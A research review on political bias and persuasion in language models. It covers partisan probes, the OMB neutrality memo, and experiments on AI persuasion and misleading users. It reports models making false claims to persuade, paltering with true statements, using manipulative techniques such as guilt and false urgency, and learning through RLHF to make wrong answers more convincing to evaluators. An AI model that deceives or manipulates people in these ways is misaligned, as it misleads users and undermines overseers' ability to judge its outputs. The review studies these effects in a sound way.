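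The narrower range is harder to interpret than the text. Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship at all. The Instruct model also used fewer internal features of any kind across the prompts (244, compared with 706 for the base model), so some of the narrowing may come from its uniform way of answering and have little to do with politics.

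The Instruct model's text did not lean right, but its average score was 0.169, on the Republican side. Tam broke the score into parts. About two thirds was a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. Of the rest that Tam could attribute to particular features, most came from one that responded to numbered points, citations and formal language. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam used to describe this feature's partisan split. A developer who used the probe as a bias score would partly be measuring format, and a model could move closer to "neutral" by using fewer numbered lists.

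Tam next added selected political features to the hidden states while the models were writing. When Tam strengthened a feature for attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model still described what the programs were designed to do. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

"Cut" may be too strong, because in Tam's earlier work, pushing the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction did produce partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong party. Tam also points out that adding a feature shifted the partisan score equally in both models. This isn't separate evidence that the structure survived, because adding the same numbers to any hidden state changes its score by the same amount. The probe's accuracy on the Instruct model is better evidence.

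The 84 neutral outputs show that this model usually presents several perspectives when a prompt allows it. They don't show whether it would agree or disagree with a policy if forced to choose. Tam suggests that forced choices, which other researchers often use, may explain why they find a left lean. The outputs also don't show what would happen in a long conversation that revealed the user's politics. Tam worries that such cues could bring back partisan writing, but did not test this.

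Some remaining partisan structure is desirable, because a model must be able to tell each side's views apart to describe them in terms that side would accept, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. The structure would be a problem if it influenced answers when nobody had asked for a partisan view, and neutral wording on 84 short prompts can't show whether it does.

### Why the habits can't be traced to one reward

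A neutrality reward might encourage stock remarks like Llama's phrase about "a complex and sensitive topic." But Meta trained that model with preference pairs for many purposes at once, so the phrase may have come from pairs that favored political balance or from people's preference for cautious answers. A similar phrase in another company's model could have either cause, or it could come from safety training or a system prompt.

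The results for Claude models don't establish that rewarding balance teaches a model to evade. Claude 3 was the first model to receive character training, and Claude 3 Opus had the highest sentiment consistency and the lowest helpfulness consistency of the released models that Phan and colleagues tested. That pattern would fit a model that learned to evade because it was rewarded for balance, but Opus 4.7, which also had character training, was far more helpful and less consistent in sentiment. Anthropic changed the traits, the safety training and the underlying model between the two, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

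Claude's 95% for even-handedness doesn't show that rewarding political traits worked, because Gemini scored 97% and may have been trained quite differently. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train two copies of one model identically, except for rewarding political traits in only one, and then compare how often each copy avoided a conclusion, omitted a relevant fact or used loaded language.

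### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

Developers also have a commercial reason to want a bias score. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what the administration calls "woke" AI in the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget's December memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models.

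The memo sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful about facts, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

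According to Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models under the memo. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies also had to review existing contracts and bring them into compliance, and had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal rules. The policy was still in force in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on applying the two principles to its purchases.

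A company can measure a model's bias for a buyer without training the model to lower the score, but it has a reason to do both if the score affects sales. A single neutrality score would also cover only one of the two principles. In the river example, a model that replaced the documented accusation with a remark about "concerns" might score as more neutral, but it would fail the requirement to be truthful about what the owners knew.

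## Whether text without flagged rhetoric can still mislead readers

Penalizing fallacies and emotional wording rests on the assumption that text without them is safer to believe. Experiments with readers support this only in part. People reject some invalid arguments, but the number of factual claims in a text seems to change their minds more than its rhetoric does. They seldom notice which claims are false, and a detector that looks only for rhetorical faults doesn't check whether the claims are true.

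### What made AI messages persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The models ranged from a tiny one with half a billion parameters to leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.5. Each model tried to persuade the participant to accept a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

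The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt to focus on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points. Two prompts based on theories of persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic one. Moral reframing ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

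Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation averaged 0.76, but with so few prompts to compare, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

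An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims accurate. But the most persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the newer of two GPT-4o versions was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. The instruction to argue from evidence led these models to make more false claims, even though it sounds like a remedy for bad rhetoric.

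The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making more claims. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Readers who don't notice false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group of people. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it.

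Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The AI models were more persuasive than the human persuaders but used fewer emphatic words, so a detector that penalizes emphatic wording could have given the AI models the better score.

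Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Political positions rarely have a correct answer, so a change of opinion doesn't show that anyone was misled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, probability and logic that do have one. Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. If they never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had always argued for wrong ones persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. They needed information from outside the conversations to tell the two assistants apart.

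### Misleading people with true statements

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to argue accurately. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A fact-checking model later rated 91% of the theories false. The table compares three versions of GPT-4o, with belief measured from 0 to 100.

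| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting the theory | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, with permission to lie | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The accuracy rule cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds and left debunking nearly as effective as before. This is good evidence that checking facts helps, because the rule mostly weakened the side that was wrong. A penalty on emotional wording would not obviously favor the correct side.

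Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the remaining conversations, promotion had 64% of the standard version's effect.

Costello and colleagues attribute much of what remained to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can choose suggestive facts and omit the context that explains them. In the river example, a company might truthfully write, "The plant passed every state inspection last year," even though the inspectors had never tested for lead. A detector would have no reason to flag that wording.

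### What a ban on emotional appeals might leave

None of these researchers trained a model to avoid fallacies or emotional appeals, so this paragraph is an inference. Suppose a developer rewards a model for making a strong case when a user asks for one and penalizes it for emotional appeals. The model can then keep its reward by using more claims that sound factual. It might replace "they poisoned children" with "children near the plant are 3.4 times as likely to develop learning difficulties". A fallacy detector would probably not flag that figure even if the model made it up.

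*Mind What You Ask For* (2025) gives this some indirect support. It found that models prompted to persuade rationally relied most on authority and social proof (evidence of what other people do or believe), and that they cited facts, research, scientists and institutions. If the fallacy list penalizes those appeals too, the model might give a figure without its source, which would make it harder for a reader to check.

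This inference could be wrong for two reasons. Facts were already the most effective means of persuasion in the 2025 experiments, so a model might be using as many as it can before any penalty is applied. And if the reward doesn't favor a strong case, training wouldn't push the model to add claims, and its writing could become vague instead.

### Wrong answers with fewer obvious errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs.

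The two versions of the passage task used different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people check code.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

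| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passage questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers hardly became more accurate. Examples and comments from the evaluators suggest why. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or contain an obvious error about causes. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more believable. Wen and colleagues didn't count these faults, so we can't tell from their figures how much each one contributed.

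In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. The model being trained therefore often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it, so sounding convincing was the main way to earn a higher score.

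They repeated the version with the general reward, this time restoring the passages and using a newer model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people.

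In their reply, the original researchers defended the setup as realistic. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long texts, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because human raters don't have time to check a long article. The second defense is only partly convincing, since their own evaluators had three minutes to search the passage.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading text, although Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' reactions are still evidence about the texts, because a fault in the model's training doesn't change how people responded to what it wrote. The evaluators approved more wrong answers when the arguments had fewer obvious flaws. A fallacy penalty that removed only the obvious flaws could have the same effect, though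 nobody has tested this.

### When fallacies and manipulation matter

Bad logic can also make readers suspicious. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 people true and false statements, such as news headlines, with verdicts from GPT-3. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some came with an explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than a wrong verdict alone did. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The two kinds did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so a score based on those features could not have told them apart.

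Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, the difference was similar in size (0.31) but not statistically significant. This suggests readers notice some gaps in reasoning. The finding supports teaching models to reason validly when their facts are right, but repairing the logic of a false explanation could make the falsehood easier to believe.

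Manipulative techniques sometimes work, which is the best argument for penalizing them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to a model told to use techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Another talked to a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive, and a third read one-sided information cards.

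On public policy, the manipulative model used at least one such technique in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the other model, but it was not significantly more persuasive. On other topics, it did better on some measures, more often strengthening people's existing views about investments and reversing their preference between two health supplements.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning opponents and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are exploratory correlations, and the model may have tried guilt more often on people who were already resisting. Still, a score that penalizes every technique equally would not reflect any such difference. Flattery could matter more than fear, since Jones and colleagues found that it was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

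### Vivid warnings and vague answers

Emotional wording often makes no difference to how convincing an argument seems. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) compares arguments rewritten to be more or less emotional without changing their meaning. In over half of cases, people's judgements did not change. When they did, emotion made arguments more convincing more often than it made them less convincing.

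This extra persuasion might lead more people to act on a true warning, though a defender of the penalty could call it unearned because the evidence is the same in both versions. How convincing people find a text also doesn't show how well they understand it. To test whether vivid wording helps people grasp a real danger, researchers could give one group the blunt sentence about the poisoned river and another a calm version with the same facts. They could then ask both groups how likely a child is to fall ill and compare the answers with the medical evidence.

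A vague text can leave readers with a false belief even if it contains no false statement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the plant poisoned the water, and Bayes' theorem describes how they respond. If a newspaper would print the documented accusation with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false, reading it raises the reader's estimate to about 93%. If the newspaper would print the remark about "concerns" with probability 0.9 if the plant had poisoned the water and 0.5 if it hadn't, that remark raises the estimate only to about 44%. (All these figures are invented.)

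Experiments that record only whether people switch sides would miss part of this effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticizes most earlier studies for treating influence as a yes-or-no outcome. In the debunking results, one-sided arguments against mostly false theories lowered belief by 11 to 13 points, which gives a rough idea of how much correction might be lost if a reply were vague. Costello and colleagues did not test a two-sided reply, so it is unclear how much of that correction would remain if a model gave both sides equal space.

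### Helping readers instead

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. Their results make this plausible, but they did not test such training. They also cite their own 2023 experiment, in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI system framed its explanation as a question. In their study of deceptive explanations, people who did better on a standard test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion.

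The evidence for corrections is stronger. After the standard GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But the rebuttal came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had just read, which few readers get in everyday life. Lessons in spotting fallacies would be easier to provide to many people, but they would be little help with a true sentence about a plant passing its inspections, because a reader would have to find out what the inspectors tested.
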